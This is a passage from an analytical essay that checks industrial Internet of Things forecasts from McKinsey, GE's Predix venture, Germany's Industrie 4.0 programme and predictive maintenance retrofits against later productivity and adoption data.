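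The claim about value is also doubtful. McKinsey defines "perceived value" as the user's belief that the technology is worth the investment. Yet Chui and colleagues report that factories often face higher costs at scale than they estimated during pilots, and that many small and medium-sized businesses find the technology too expensive. They attribute a quarter of the shortfall to lower impact, meaning the technology delivered less value to users than McKinsey had expected.

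Experts and business leaders may also not be the best people to ask why customers stayed away. When Eurostat surveyed the public in 2022, 41 percent of people who had never used a connected device said the main reason was that they didn't need one, according to EU Reporter. Ten percent said cost, and 8 percent said privacy. The survey covered individuals, so it doesn't show what manufacturers thought, but lack of need was by far the most common of these reasons even in the market that beat its forecast.

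The evidence of value is better for manufacturers that did adopt. The OECD's *Case study on Internet of Things in manufacturing* examines firms in Germany and Brazil and concludes that IoT made them more competitive by reducing costs. However, firms that expect to benefit are more likely to adopt, so these results don't show what other firms would gain.

McKinsey has a commercial interest in this diagnosis. Mark Patel, who led the review with Chui and Collins, also led the firm's IoT consulting business. A client whose main problem is organizational change has more reason to hire a consultancy than one waiting for cheaper or more compatible equipment. The diagnosis could still be right, but the cut to the forecast is more credible because it went against the firm's interest.

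### The missing score for 2025

McKinsey appears not to have published another review, although the target year, 2025, has passed. The revised forecast still required value to grow by about 30 percent a year from 2020, to nearly four times as much by 2025. McKinsey raised its 2025 forecast for offices by about half, even though their 2020 value was below expectations and the pandemic had emptied many buildings. To meet that forecast, the value in offices had to grow at least fivefold.

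By IoT Analytics' count, the number of IoT devices rose by only about 80 percent over those five years. The average device would therefore have had to become about twice as valuable for even the lower forecast to come true. That could happen if many companies moved from pilots to routine use and acted on data they were already collecting. Otherwise, the total value for 2025 was probably below the revised range too.

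## General Electric's industrial software platform, Predix

General Electric (GE), the American maker of jet engines, turbines and medical scanners, published its own forecast in November 2012, three years before McKinsey's. GE then spent billions of dollars on software meant to earn it a share of the predicted gains. Its forecast can therefore be checked against both national productivity statistics and GE's own sales.

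### Where the trillions came from

GE called connected machines the "industrial internet". According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Can Sensors Fuel Productivity Growth?*, GE strategist Peter Evans and GE chief economist Marco Annunziata predicted that these machines would add 1 to 1.5 percentage points to annual US productivity growth (growth in output per hour worked) until 2030.

GE's *A European Perspective* (2013), by Annunziata's team, repeated the reasoning. US productivity had grown by about 1.5 percent a year for 25 years, then by more than 3 percent a year in the decade after 1995, as firms adopted computers and the internet. GE assumed the industrial internet could return growth to that peak. The extra 1 to 1.5 points are therefore roughly the increase in growth during the earlier boom, not a sum of savings from particular machines.

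If incomes grow by 1 percent a year, they are 22 percent higher after 20 years. With an extra percentage point of annual growth they are 49 percent higher, and with an extra 1.5 points, 64 percent higher. The extra growth therefore adds 27 to 42 percent of today's income, close to the 25 to 40 percent that GE published.

GE assumed the rest of the world would achieve half the US gain, and forecast an extra $10 trillion to $15 trillion of global GDP by 2030. The US economy was worth about $15 trillion when GE made the forecast. A gain of 25 to 40 percent comes to between $4 trillion and $6 trillion, so more than half of the forecast depended on other countries. GE called its assumption about them conservative, but Europe had not shared in the previous acceleration. GE itself reported that productivity growth in the European Union had slowed from 2.4 to 1.5 percent a year during the American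 boom.

GE made the forecast look modest with examples of what a 1 percent saving would be worth. In commercial aviation, saving 1 percent of fuel would be worth $30 billion over 15 years, or $2 billion a year on an annual fuel bill of about $200 billion. The same method gave $66 billion for fuel in gas-fired power plants, $63 billion for health care, $27 billion for rail fuel and $90 billion for investment in oil and gas. GE had not measured any of these savings and simply assumed 1 percent of each large bill could be saved.

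The examples also fall far short of the headline figure of $10 trillion to $15 trillion. They total $276 billion, or about $18 billion a year if they all cover 15 years, as the aviation figure does. GE thought the industrial internet could apply to $82 trillion of the world's output by 2025. Saving 1 percent of that would yield $0.8 trillion a year, and reaching the headline figure would take a gain of 12 to 18 percent.

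### US productivity since the forecast

GE expected the gains to start in industry and then spread, so manufacturing is the first place to look for them. The table draws on Gordon and Ryu's *Does the Import Invasion Explain the Disappearance of Productivity Growth* (2026), FRED's *Manufacturing Sector* (2026), The Productivity Institute's *Q3 2025 US Productivity Rebounds* and the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), and all the figures come from official data. Nonfarm business makes up about three quarters of the US economy.

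| Sector | Period | Productivity growth (percent a year) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | 1987–2010 | 3.3 | Gordon and Ryu |
| Manufacturing | 2012–2024 | −0.5 | FRED |
| Manufacturing | end of 2019 to third quarter of 2025 | 0.4 | The Productivity Institute |
| Nonfarm business | end of 2007 to end of 2019 | 1.5 | Bureau of Labor Statistics |
| Nonfarm business | end of 2019 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.2 | Bureau of Labor Statistics |

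American factories produced less per hour of work in 2024 than in 2012. The manufacturing rows use different official series, so their levels can't be compared directly, but none of them shows a boom after 2012. In the most recent data, manufacturing productivity rose by 1.8 percent in 2025 and by 0.4 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, which left it 0.6 percent above its 2017 level.

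Some of the slump may be measurement error. If statisticians miss improvements in the quality of goods, they overstate inflation and understate output. Gordon and Ryu correct for this, which raises estimated productivity growth for 2010 to 2023 from −0.3 to 0.7 percent a year. But the correction raises estimated growth before 2010 even more, so the slowdown remains.

Weak productivity growth does not strictly refute GE's claim, which compared growth with and without the industrial internet. Something else may have pulled growth down. Gordon and Ryu mainly blame imports, which closed plants and squeezed the profits that pay for investment and research. But if the industrial internet had added even one percentage point a year, manufacturing productivity would have fallen by about 1.5 percent a year for 12 years without it. Lashkari and Pearce (2026), in *The Anatomy of the U.S. Manufacturing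 Productivity Slowdown*, also find that the slowdown was broad-based. That makes it less likely that productivity rose quickly at a large group of connected factories while the others held down the average.

Productivity has done better across the wider economy. In nonfarm business, it has grown 0.7 percentage points a year faster since the end of 2019 than in the previous business cycle, and in 2024 it grew 3.2 percent, as fast as GE had hoped. Growth in total factor productivity, the part of output growth that extra equipment and labour do not explain, rose by less, from 0.6 to 1.0 percent a year, according to Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026).

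Little of this acceleration seems to have come from factories, since manufacturing productivity rose by only 0.3 percent in 2024. Connected machines in power, transport or health care, which GE includes in the industrial internet, may have contributed. But even if they caused the entire acceleration, it was smaller than GE's lowest assumption and began seven years after the forecast.

### What Predix was meant to do

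GE used the slump in industrial productivity growth to sell Predix, its software platform for industrial machines. In slides for investors, GE (2016) put that growth at 4 percent a year from 1991 to 2010 and 1 percent a year from 2011 to 2015, and offered a combination of physics and data analysis as the remedy.

On a wind turbine, for example, sensors were supposed to send readings of wind speed, power output and motor condition to Predix, where software would compare them with a "digital twin", a virtual model of that turbine. The software could then predict a breakdown or suggest a better time for maintenance. *Predix at GE*, a student paper from Harvard's D3 Institute, compares the platform to an operating system for heavy industry. GE, its customers and outside developers would all write applications for Predix, much as developers do for a phone. GE (2015) said it would create the world's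 largest marketplace for industrial apps.

GE also wanted to protect its existing business. The slides call the platform a "defense against disintermediation" and mention a service backlog of about $210 billion. If an airline used another company's software to decide when its engines needed repair, that company would come between GE and its customer.

In September 2015 GE put its software teams into a new unit, GE Digital, under Bill Ruh. That month chief executive Jeff Immelt said that GE had about $6 billion in software orders and would like to reach $10 billion by 2020. GE then corrected the target to $15 billion, according to Business Insider's *GE is on track to become a 'top 10 software company'* (2015). Going from $6 billion to $15 billion in five years requires 20 percent annual growth, the rate Immelt gave for the business at the time, so the target matches a simple extension of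 that rate to 2020.

It was also unclear what the billions measured. Immelt spoke of $6 billion in orders, while RFID Journal's *GE Continues March Toward Digital Factories* (2015) reported the same figure as revenue. IndustryWeek's *GE Sees $15 Billion in Software Sales in Digital Transformation* reports Immelt's figure of $5 billion in sales and a goal of at least $1 billion in digital sales for each of GE's industrial units.

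### The halt in 2017

A Reuters investigation from August 2017, *GE shifts strategy, financial targets for digital business after missteps* (Fox Business), gives the most detailed account of what went wrong. By then Immelt had spent six years and more than $4 billion on making GE a "digital industrial" company. The digital budget for 2017 was $2.1 billion, up from $1.4 billion the year before. Yet GE Digital had paused in May and June for a "time-out" to repair Predix, which had bugs and was behind schedule.

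GE had also given up its own data centres. Its engineers had first advised building them to house a "Predix Cloud", but Amazon and Microsoft were spending tens of billions of dollars on their own data centres. About a year before the Reuters report, GE decided to run Predix in Amazon's data centres.

Under its new chief executive, John Flannery, GE cut back its efforts to win customers in new industries and concentrated on existing customers in energy, aviation, and oil and gas. *New GE Chief Confirms Narrower Focus for Industrial Cloud* (Darrow, 2017) reports that Flannery also listed health care, rail and mining.

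GE lowered its 2020 "digital" target from $15 billion to $12 billion by excluding $3 billion of hardware for gas-fired power plants, which had made up a fifth of the original target. An earlier figure also looks doubtful. In 2016, GE said its software orders for the year would exceed $7 billion. But Reuters reported orders of $2.3 billion for the first half of 2017, up 24 percent, which implies only about $1.9 billion for the first half of 2016. GE was probably counting different things in the two order figures.

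Orders were growing too slowly to reach even the $12 billion in 2020. If orders in the second half of 2017 matched the first and then kept growing by 24 percent a year, they would reach about $8.8 billion in 2020. GE Digital's finance chief argued that subscriptions would build up over time. But the unit earned less than expected in 2017, according to CIO Dive.

### The sale of the software

In 2018 GE put its digital business up for sale. By the end of the year it had decided to set up a separate company for industrial IoT software instead, and Ruh was leaving. The announcement, ManufacturingTomorrow's *GE Advances Digital Leadership with Launch of $1.2 Billion Industrial IoT Software*, describes a $1.2 billion business. If that figure is annual revenue, it was 8 percent of the original target.

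GE later split into three companies, for aerospace, health care and energy. The energy company, GE Vernova, ended up with Proficy, a set of programs for supervising machines, managing production and storing plant data. It sold Proficy to the investment firm TPG for $600 million, according to DLA Piper (2026), a law firm that advised on the sale. TPG combined Proficy with two products from the American software company PTC to form a new firm, Velotic, according to TPG's *Velotic Launches to Shape Future of Industrial & Manufacturing Software*.

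The $600 million should not be treated as the return on the $4 billion that GE had spent. By 2018, GE had sold production-management software for nearly 20 years, starting well before Predix. Proficy has more than 20,000 customers, who use it for tasks that factories had computerised long before anyone spoke of an industrial internet. Predix is not among the three product lines that Velotic lists. GE Vernova also kept most of its software business. According to TPG, Proficy brought in only about 20 percent of the revenue of GE Vernova's electrification software unit. The rest includes GridOS, which helps utilities run electricity grids.

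### Which causes have evidence behind them

The evidence is strongest for the difficulty of building one platform for many kinds of machine. GE already had many algorithms for monitoring its equipment, but people familiar with the system told Reuters anonymously that GE's businesses had written them in different programming languages and kept them on separate systems. Moving them to Predix took longer than expected. GE then bought two software companies, Meridium and ServiceMax, whose code also needed converting. GE executives confirmed the technical problems and the delays. These problems arose before GE reached customers' plants, where it would also have to connect old machines from other makers.

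Ruh told Reuters that the biggest thing GE had learned was to focus on applications, which executives had come to see as more profitable than the platform alone and better at winning business. Customers wanted a particular problem solved, and a general platform left much of that work undone.

One company, the fracking-pump maker Stewart & Stevenson, said so publicly. It met GE about Predix in 2015 and quickly turned the software down. Its technology chief, Chris Harvell, thought GE couldn't adapt Predix to his customers' needs and would charge a lot to try. He chose a pilot with Flutura, a 100-person firm that could easily write custom code. This is good evidence of why GE lost one sale, but it doesn't show how many others GE lost for the same reason.

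Commentators argue that custom work also damaged the platform. According to the Harvard student paper, GE Digital had to show a profit, so it took on short consulting projects for industrial companies when it should have been developing software that many customers could use. The paper's source is an opinion article, and the claim remains an inference. The claim is consistent with Harvell's complaint, since GE could have done too much custom work to build a good platform and still too little to satisfy every customer.

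Competition with the cloud companies is well documented by GE's own managers. Ruh said that GE could not match their investment. Ganesh Bell, chief digital officer of GE's power business, called basic computing a "race to the bottom" in an interview for *Here's Why GE Shelved Plans to Build its Own Amazon-Like Cloud* (Darrow, 2017). This competition explains some of the wasted money and time, but probably not the weak sales, because two large utilities told Darrow that they didn't mind which company's cloud ran Predix. One of them, Exelon, had written into its contract that it wanted the lowest cost and expected GE to pass on any savings.

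Critics have also accused GE of counting sales to its own divisions as success. GE's finance chief, Jeff Bornstein, said that the new definition of digital revenue would avoid double-counting, which suggests that the old one did not. GE also cited more than $600 million of internal productivity gains as proof of Predix's strength. Neither fact shows how much of the reported revenue came from GE itself. Outsiders could not work this out because GE Digital was not one of the segments whose results GE reported to investors, as Fenwick's *GE Digital Update* points out.

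There is less evidence that customers refused to share their data. A power company might plausibly worry about doing so, because its operating data would show GE, its supplier, how much it depends on each machine. But Exelon and the New York Power Authority talked to Darrow about price and performance, and the only data restriction they raised was the government's security rules for nuclear plants. Both were already customers, however, and a company that refused to share data would be less likely to become one.

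GE's financial trouble came too late to explain Predix's technical failure. By August 2018, GE had about $77 billion of debt and had promised to sell $20 billion of assets, according to Robotics and Automation News (2018). This helps explain why GE wanted to sell its digital business, and perhaps why it didn't wait longer for Predix to improve. But Predix needed its two-month repair in the spring of 2017, when GE was still increasing the budget. Reuters partly blamed the digital business for that year's 25 percent fall in GE's share price.

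Fenwick, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, thinks GE's leaders struggled because running a software business takes different skills from running a manufacturer. That may well be true, but Fenwick made the judgment after the fact, and Forrester sells advice to companies attempting the same change.

### Was it GE or the market?

If GE's mistakes were the main problem, rivals that avoided them should have done well. Some won business that GE wanted. Uptake, a Chicago startup, signed a deal to analyse data from thousands of wind turbines owned by Berkshire Hathaway Energy subsidiaries, including turbines that GE had built. C3 IoT won a contract with the French utility Engie, a GE customer, although Engie later signed an agreement with GE too. These deals show that some customers preferred another supplier, but they don't show that the suppliers made money or that customers used the software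 widely. Many industrial pilots stalled regardless of supplier.

PTC is a better test because it specialised in software, had more than 30,000 customers and did not have a troubled conglomerate to support. Its products included ThingWorx, an industrial IoT platform, and Kepware, which connects industrial equipment to other software. GE announced a partnership with PTC in 2015. Yet PTC sold both products to TPG, completing the sale in March 2026, according to Baker McKenzie (2026).

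A company can sell a business that is doing well, and TPG presumably expects to profit from Proficy. Graessle, in *Proficy Steps Out On Its Own With TPG Acquisition From GE Vernova*, sees the sale as part of a wider trend in which industrial firms invest in their core markets and sell software businesses that need a different kind of attention.

Better management could have saved GE much of the $4 billion, but it probably could not have produced the $15 billion in sales that GE had expected from its digital business by 2020. GE thought the market would be worth $225 billion a year. Velotic, which combines Proficy, ThingWorx and Kepware, has revenue of more than $300 million, according to TPG. These three established products, two of them from a software specialist, together earn about 2 percent of what GE once planned to earn alone. Siemens and other large suppliers may have sold far more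 than Velotic, so its revenue does not measure the whole market.

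## Germany's Industrie 4.0 programme

While GE tried to build an industrial platform on its own, Germany's federal government, research institutes and industry associations worked together on a national programme, Industrie 4.0. Three of its initiators announced it in the engineering weekly VDI nachrichten (2011) on 1 April, shortly before the Hannover trade fair. They wanted Germany to be the leading supplier of the industrial Internet of Things by 2020, and they expected the new way of manufacturing to replace the old one over the next decade.

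Wolf-Dieter Lukas ran the research ministry's department for key technologies, Wolfgang Wahlster ran the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, and Henning Kagermann ran the engineering academy acatech. Kagermann had also led the planning-software company SAP until 2009. The three worried about how a high-wage country could keep its factories. They described a factory in which an unfinished part would carry data on how each machine should process it, so no central controller would have to direct the work.

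On 8 April 2013, a working group presented its recommendations to Chancellor Angela Merkel, according to acatech. The next day, the associations of the IT, machinery and electrical industries (BITKOM, VDMA and ZVEI) founded Plattform Industrie 4.0 to coordinate the work. In a white paper, Plattform Industrie 4.0 (2014) repeated the 2020 goal. The government set aside up to €200 million for research, a small sum compared with what it hoped companies would spend.

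Nobody defined "leading supplier" by market share or ranking, so it is hard to tell whether Germany met the goal. Associations and consultancies published more specific forecasts in 2014 and 2015.

### An extra €78 billion by 2025

BITKOM commissioned one of these forecasts from a Fraunhofer research institute, and Deutsche Telekom, Infineon and SAP helped pay for it. Bauer, Schlund and colleagues (2014) estimated in *Industrie 4.0* how much the technology could raise yearly value added (sales minus purchases from other firms) in six sectors by 2025. They interviewed experts about the productivity gain to expect in each sector, then multiplied that gain by the sector's value added in 2013.

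| Sector | Value added, 2013 (€ billion) | Expected gain by 2025 (percent) | Extra value added (€ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machinery | 76.8 | 30 | 23.0 |
| Cars and parts | 74.0 | 20 | 14.8 |
| IT and telecoms | 93.7 | 15 | 14.1 |
| Electrical equipment | 40.3 | 30 | 12.1 |
| Chemicals | 40.1 | 30 | 12.0 |
| Farming and forestry | 18.6 | 15 | 2.8 |
| All six | 343.3 | 23 | 78.8 |

The total is less precise than it looks, because it comes from only three round numbers, 15, 20 and 30 percent. Bauer and colleagues profile eight experts, all from companies that had already tried the technology, and at least two of them worked for the study's sponsors. The estimates were probably not independent of earlier ones. Bauer and colleagues cite the working group's recommendations, which also give 30 percent as an upper limit. They also cite Cisco's forecast of 50 billion connected devices by 2020,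 and refer to GE and McKinsey for still higher estimates of the benefits.

The more serious problem is that Bauer and colleagues assigned the full gain to 2025, which amounts to assuming complete adoption within 12 years. They had estimated the effect of using the technology everywhere in a sector, but wrote that it was "completely open" how long this would take and that nobody could forecast the speed. If firms producing half of the value added had adopted the technology by 2025, the same method would give a gain of €39 billion. If the share were a quarter, which is close to McKinsey's estimate for managing factory operations worldwide in 2020, the gain would be about €20 billion.

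The foreword omitted some of this uncertainty. BITKOM's president promised "at least" €78 billion there, whereas Bauer and colleagues wrote "up to" €78 billion in their closing chapter.

They also roughly estimated the gain for the whole economy at €267 billion, which doesn't match their description of the method. They say they took the result for the six sectors and assumed half the percentage gain everywhere else, which would give about €306 billion. Applying the halved gain to the entire economy, including the six sectors, gives roughly the published figure.

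### Four in five firms digitized within five years

In October 2014 the consultancy PwC published *Industrie 4.0* (Geissbauer, Schrauf and colleagues, 2014), a survey of 235 German companies. *Industrie 4.0* reported that 24 percent had highly digitized horizontal value chains (with suppliers and customers) and 20 percent had highly digitized vertical ones (from sales to production). The companies expected these shares to reach 86 and 80 percent in five years. The report concluded that Industry 4.0 was not hype and would soon be a reality in most industrial companies.

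The companies rated themselves on a five-point scale, and a 4 or a 5 counted as high. Two managers who had each connected one production line with the same equipment might choose a 4 and a 2. The sample was also unusual. About 70 percent of the companies had yearly sales above €100 million, 44 percent said they were among the top three in their world market, and a fifth were in IT and telecoms, the industry that sells the technology. PwC sells advice on digitization, and Siemens and VDMA supported the survey.

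The results by company size averaged the two kinds of value chain.

| Yearly sales | Highly digitized in 2014 (percent) | Expected in five years (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Above €5 billion | 31 | 92 |
| €1 billion to €5 billion | 22 | 79 |
| €500 million to €1 billion | 13 | 85 |
| €100 million to €500 million | 20 | 82 |
| Below €100 million | 27 | 82 |

Managers of the smallest companies thought they were already ahead of most larger ones and expected to finish only ten points behind the largest. This is hard to reconcile with official data on firm size, and managers may have understood the question differently. A company with one modern workshop can call itself highly digitized more easily than one with 40 plants on three continents.

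The companies also said they would spend an average of 3.3 percent of their sales on Industry 4.0 each year. Geissbauer and colleagues applied the rates for five industries to those industries' total sales and estimated spending of €40 billion a year until 2020. More than a quarter of that came from the car industry, where they had surveyed about 45 suppliers and assumed the same rate for the carmakers.

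The Fraunhofer figures suggest that the total was much too high. Geissbauer and colleagues expected electrical and electronics companies to invest €6.0 billion a year in Industry 4.0, but Bauer and colleagues put the electrical equipment sector's entire investment at €5.8 billion a year. The two definitions of the sector may differ a little, and some of the spending could fall under research and development, but companies would hardly have put all their investment into one programme. More likely, managers counted machines and software they would have bought anyway.

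No statistical office measures "highly digitized" value chains, so the 80 percent forecast can't be checked exactly against official data. The use of planning software is a partial check, because a firm without it will struggle to connect its sales department to its machines. In 2025, six years after the survey's target date, only 41 percent of small enterprises in the EU had such software. That figure covers every industry, and many companies in PwC's smallest group were larger than those the EU calls small. Still, it makes a rate of 82 percent among ordinary small manufacturers in 2019 very unlikely.

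### Boston Consulting Group's moving horizon

Boston Consulting Group (BCG) also made its forecast for Germany, which it described as a recognized world leader in industrial automation. BCG's *Industry 4.0 Lifts Automation and Mass Customization to New Levels* (April 2015) predicted that the technology would transform production in the next five to ten years and could raise German GDP by about 1 percent and employment by about 6 percent within ten years. *BCG*, a summary on the trade site Consultancy.uk, puts the productivity gain in German manufacturing at €90 billion to €150 billion over the same five to ten years. Manufacturers would save 15 to 25 percent of their conversion costs, which are production costs excluding materials.

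Five months later, BCG's *Man and Machine in Industry 4.0* (2015) put the change 10 to 15 years away while citing the April report, which moved the deadline from 2020–2025 to 2025–2030. For the later report, BCG had analysed how ten applications would affect 40 groups of jobs in 23 German industries, and perhaps this closer look made the consultants more cautious. Anyone who scores the forecast has to choose between the two date ranges, and the later one doesn't end until 2030.

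Some forecasts from these years are closer than they look. Roland Berger (2015), another consultancy, expected the digital transformation to add €425 billion in Germany by 2025, more than five times the Fraunhofer figure. But the Fraunhofer figure is the gain in the single year 2025, while Roland Berger's is probably a total for the decade, since its matching estimate for Europe is a total "over the next ten years". If the Fraunhofer gain had grown evenly from zero in 2013, it would have added up to about €500 billion.

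### What happened to productivity and adoption

The three main forecasts can be compared as yearly productivity gains. Bauer and colleagues expected 1.7 percent a year for 12 years in their six sectors. The companies in PwC's survey expected 3.3 percent a year for five years. BCG's forecast gain of €90 billion to €150 billion equals 18 to 30 percent of German manufacturing's value added in 2013, or roughly 1.7 to 2.7 percent a year if achieved over ten years.

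German manufacturing productivity instead grew more slowly in the 2010s than in the years before the financial crisis, and by 2024 industrial output was more than a tenth below its peak around 2018.

The Fraunhofer forecast compared 2025 with and without the technology, so slow growth alone doesn't refute it, just as it doesn't refute GE's. But if Bauer and colleagues were right, the six sectors would have produced 19 percent less value in 2025 without the technology than they actually did. That is plausible only if most of German industry was using it intensively.

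Adoption data make this doubtful. Eurostat's figures for 2021 suggest that only about 9 percent of EU manufacturers used connected devices in production. Germany's rate may well have been higher, but even at three times the EU average, almost three quarters of its manufacturers would not have been doing so.

Gains could be large even with a low adoption rate, because a few big companies dominate some German industries. According to Bauer and colleagues, 3.8 percent of companies in the car industry account for 95 percent of its sales, and 4.3 percent of chemical companies account for 83 percent. This is a weaker explanation for the 30 percent gain the experts expected in electrical equipment, where very small firms make up most of the sector.

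Germany has done better with AI, at least compared with other EU countries. *Firm Size and Sector Gaps in Enterprise AI Adoption* (2026) uses Eurostat data to show that 26 percent of German enterprises with at least ten people used AI in 2025, compared with 20 percent in the EU. Germany ranked eighth among the 27 member states, a respectable position but lower than its programme had aimed for in industrial technology. The rate was 23 percent among firms with 10 to 49 employees and 57 percent among the largest. These figures cover most industries outside finance and count any use of AI, even if a firm only uses a chatbot to write letters.

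### Why smaller manufacturers held back

High investment and an unclear return were the main obstacles in PwC's survey. Both are bigger problems for a small company, because part of the cost of connecting machines does not depend on how much they produce. If connecting a production line to the planning system costs €200,000 and saves 2 percent of production costs, a factory with costs of €50 million a year saves €1 million a year and recovers the investment in about ten weeks. A workshop with costs of €2 million a year saves €40,000 a year and takes five years to recover it.

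The workshop may not keep all of the saving, either. Geissbauer and colleagues explained that manufacturers could reach the expected cost reduction of 2.6 percent a year only if their suppliers also cut costs and passed the savings on. A vice president at an automation equipment maker told them that his company already demanded extensive data from its suppliers. Two of the eight Fraunhofer experts, from Bosch and a chemical plant, also hoped for better data from their suppliers. A small supplier could therefore pay for the sensors, give its customer a detailed view of its production and then be asked to lower its price.

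Even Siemens was cautious about the return on Industry 4.0. Dieter Wegener, who coordinated the company's work on it, wrote in the PwC report that the large additional benefits in each case still had to be defined. Many factories already ran highly optimised processes in a fixed sequence, and he expected further improvements to these processes to slow the introduction of anything new. His doubts are somewhat more credible because Siemens would have gained from a faster rollout. He also described the company's electronics plant in Amberg, which cut defects from 550 to 12 per million process steps over about 20 years, most of them before the term Industry 4.0 existed.

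Companies also worried about skills and security. They needed employees who could work with the new systems, and a small firm may have no one to spare for training. Thomas Kaufmann of Infineon told Bauer and colleagues that manufacturers would accept connected factories only if the technology reliably protected their process know-how. Infineon sells chips that protect data, but the concern is reasonable for a firm whose main asset is knowing how to make a particular part. Bauer and colleagues added that companies had to respect employees' rights to a say in these changes, which matter a good deal in German workplaces.

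The lack of common standards made each of these problems worse. Bauer and colleagues wrote in 2014 that standardization was only beginning, that the free exchange of components was unthinkable without it, and that companies should expect losses at the interfaces between systems in the meantime. A large manufacturer can choose one standard and require its suppliers to follow it, but a supplier with five large customers may have to support five different systems. It can be sensible for that supplier to wait until its customers agree.

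### Shared data spaces

German industry responded by agreeing on common data formats and building shared data spaces, in which companies exchange data under common rules but keep it on their own systems and decide who may use it and for what. The most prominent is Catena-X, which BMW, Mercedes-Benz, Bosch, SAP, Siemens and others founded in 2021 for the car industry. A carmaker can use it to trace a faulty batch of parts through several levels of suppliers, or to add up the carbon emissions of a component.

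In principle, this helps small suppliers because one connection can replace several customer-specific ones and the rules limit what a customer may do with the data. But it doesn't connect old machines inside the supplier's plant or determine who keeps the savings.

Catena-X began operating only in October 2023, ten years after the working group had called for common standards. That was four years after the target date in PwC's survey and two years before the end of the Fraunhofer forecast period. Catena-X's founders are mostly large companies, and a supplier can join to satisfy one customer and share only the minimum. Membership numbers are therefore a poor measure of its success, and routine data exchange among small suppliers would be a better one.

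### The case for the programme

Defenders of the programme reply that it was always a long-term direction, and the original documents offer some support for this. Bauer and colleagues expected the benefits to arrive gradually over the years. One of their experts, Christian Rusch of the farm-machinery maker Claas, thought it would take until 2025 to get enough connected machines into use because the machines last so long, although retrofits could bring some benefits much earlier. Kaufmann pointed out that few companies would build a new factory on an empty site, so cheap retrofitting would be one of the key issues. The people closest to the technology had therefore identified the problem of legacy equipment by 2014, but the forecasters who published their quotes kept the optimistic totals.

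Defenders also blame the weak figures on expensive energy and low demand, and they are partly right. When orders fall, manufacturers often keep skilled workers they expect to need later, so output per hour drops even in a well-connected factory. Firms with falling sales also put off investment. But energy prices rose sharply only in 2021 and 2022, after PwC's target date, and by then adoption was already far below the forecasts. The energy crisis can explain some of the lost output since then, but not why so few manufacturers had connected their production by 2021.

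The programme may have helped Germany's machine makers more as sellers of the technology than as users of it. A machine maker can charge for a connection when it sells the machine, even if the buyer never switches it on. Bauer and colleagues expected smart products to spread before smart production, and predicted that machinery would gain the most of the six sectors. Geissbauer and colleagues reported that companies with largely digitized products had grown faster than average over the previous three years. That doesn't prove that digitization caused the growth, since successful companies can also afford to develop new products.

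## Predictive maintenance on existing machines

A machine maker can build sensors and a network connection into new equipment, but most manufacturers already have a factory full of machines. Forecasters most often promised these manufacturers predictive maintenance, which means repairing a machine shortly before it would break down.

In 2018 the consultancy Bain surveyed more than 600 executives and found that industrial customers were already less enthusiastic about predictive maintenance than in 2016. Suppliers were ready to deliver it, but customers had found it harder to install than they expected and had struggled to get useful insights from the data. Compared with 2016, fewer customers worried about the return on connected equipment in general, but more worried about technical expertise, moving data between formats and the risks of the changeover.

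To illustrate those worries, suppose an old plant has 1,000 electric motors of various makes and ages, which drive pumps, fans and conveyors. Its owner wants a warning before any of them fails.

### Choosing machines and fitting sensors

The maintenance manager first decides which motors are worth monitoring. If a pump has a spare next to it, the cheapest policy may be to let its motor run until it breaks. *Predictive Maintenance Adoption Rates*, a comparison by the maintenance trade site Reliamag, cites a 2020 survey in which about half of American plants still ran some of their equipment this way. Monitoring also helps only if the fault gives some warning. A bearing usually vibrates more for weeks before it fails, but a circuit board can fail without any sign.

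Next, technicians fit vibration and temperature sensors to the chosen motors. They can reach some motors while the plant is running, but others sit behind guards or next to moving parts and have to wait for a scheduled stop. If the plant stops twice a year and the technicians can equip 250 motors each time, the last motor gets its sensors a year and a half after the first.

BMW's Munich plant did a similar retrofit on its robots' welding tongs. Autocar Professional's *BMW's Munich plant increasing AI use to enhance efficiency* reports that maintenance specialists spent months fitting sensors to all of the more than 600 tongs, although many of the robots are hard to reach. Workers had previously checked the tongs by eye, and the sensors now measure friction three times per shift.

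The falling price of sensors, which forecasters often cited, made little difference to the cost of fitting them to existing machines. McKinsey's *Industry 4.0 How to navigate digitization of the manufacturing sector* (2015) put the electronic parts of a connected sensor at $2.50 to $4 and expected them to cost $1 to $2 by 2020. With one sensor on each of 1,000 motors, that drop would save at most $3,000. Installation would cost $60,000 if an electrician charged $60 an hour and took an hour per motor. A finished industrial sensor, with a rugged housing and a battery or cable, also costs far more than its electronic parts.

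### Whether half the equipment has to go

Plant controls typically last 10 to 15 years, and the machines they control can last for decades. According to McKinsey's 2015 report, makers of automation equipment such as Siemens guarantee support for at least ten years, which leads to long investment cycles and cautious decisions. An owner has little reason to replace a working controller just to get better data while the supplier still stocks parts for it.

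According to a widely repeated estimate, connecting a factory would require replacing much of this equipment anyway. Chui and colleagues, citing "recent estimates", wrote in 2021 that manufacturers might have to replace 40 to 50 percent of production-line equipment to use IoT fully at scale. They listed this among the costs that hold factories back.

Their source was the World Economic Forum's *Fourth Industrial Revolution* (2019), a white paper produced with McKinsey, which used the same figure to argue the opposite. It called the idea that old equipment is a barrier a "misconception" and presented replacing 40 to 50 percent of equipment as a small change compared with the 80 to 90 percent that factories replaced when they first automated. The white paper's chart repeats one from McKinsey's 2015 report, which based the figure on a January 2015 survey of 300 experts. The American respondents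 expected companies to replace 53 percent of their equipment, the Japanese 47 percent and the Germans 44 percent. Some respondents worked for technology suppliers.

The "recent" estimate was therefore almost seven years old, and it was always a guess about the future. McKinsey has also been inconsistent about what the estimate means. The summary of the 2015 report describes 40 to 50 percent as the share of value that would come from expensive upgrades, but a later chapter describes it as the share of equipment that companies would replace. In a separate article, McKinsey wrote that 40 to 50 percent of machines would need "upgrading or replacement", which could include a motor that needs only a new sensor.

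The survey result also covered ten years. A factory that replaces its machines every 20 to 25 years will replace 40 to 50 percent of them in any decade, whether or not it wants to connect them, so the experts may have been describing ordinary turnover. Their answer is poor evidence that a manufacturer must scrap half its equipment. For predictive maintenance the real figure is probably much lower, because technicians can usually add a sensor to a machine that still works, and most of the cost of old equipment comes from connecting it.

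### Reading controllers from several makers

Vibration data alone are hard to interpret, because a healthy motor under a heavy load can vibrate as much as a worn one under a light load. To tell them apart, the software also needs the motor's speed and current. The motor's controller usually has these readings already, but different makers' controllers use different protocols for exchanging data.

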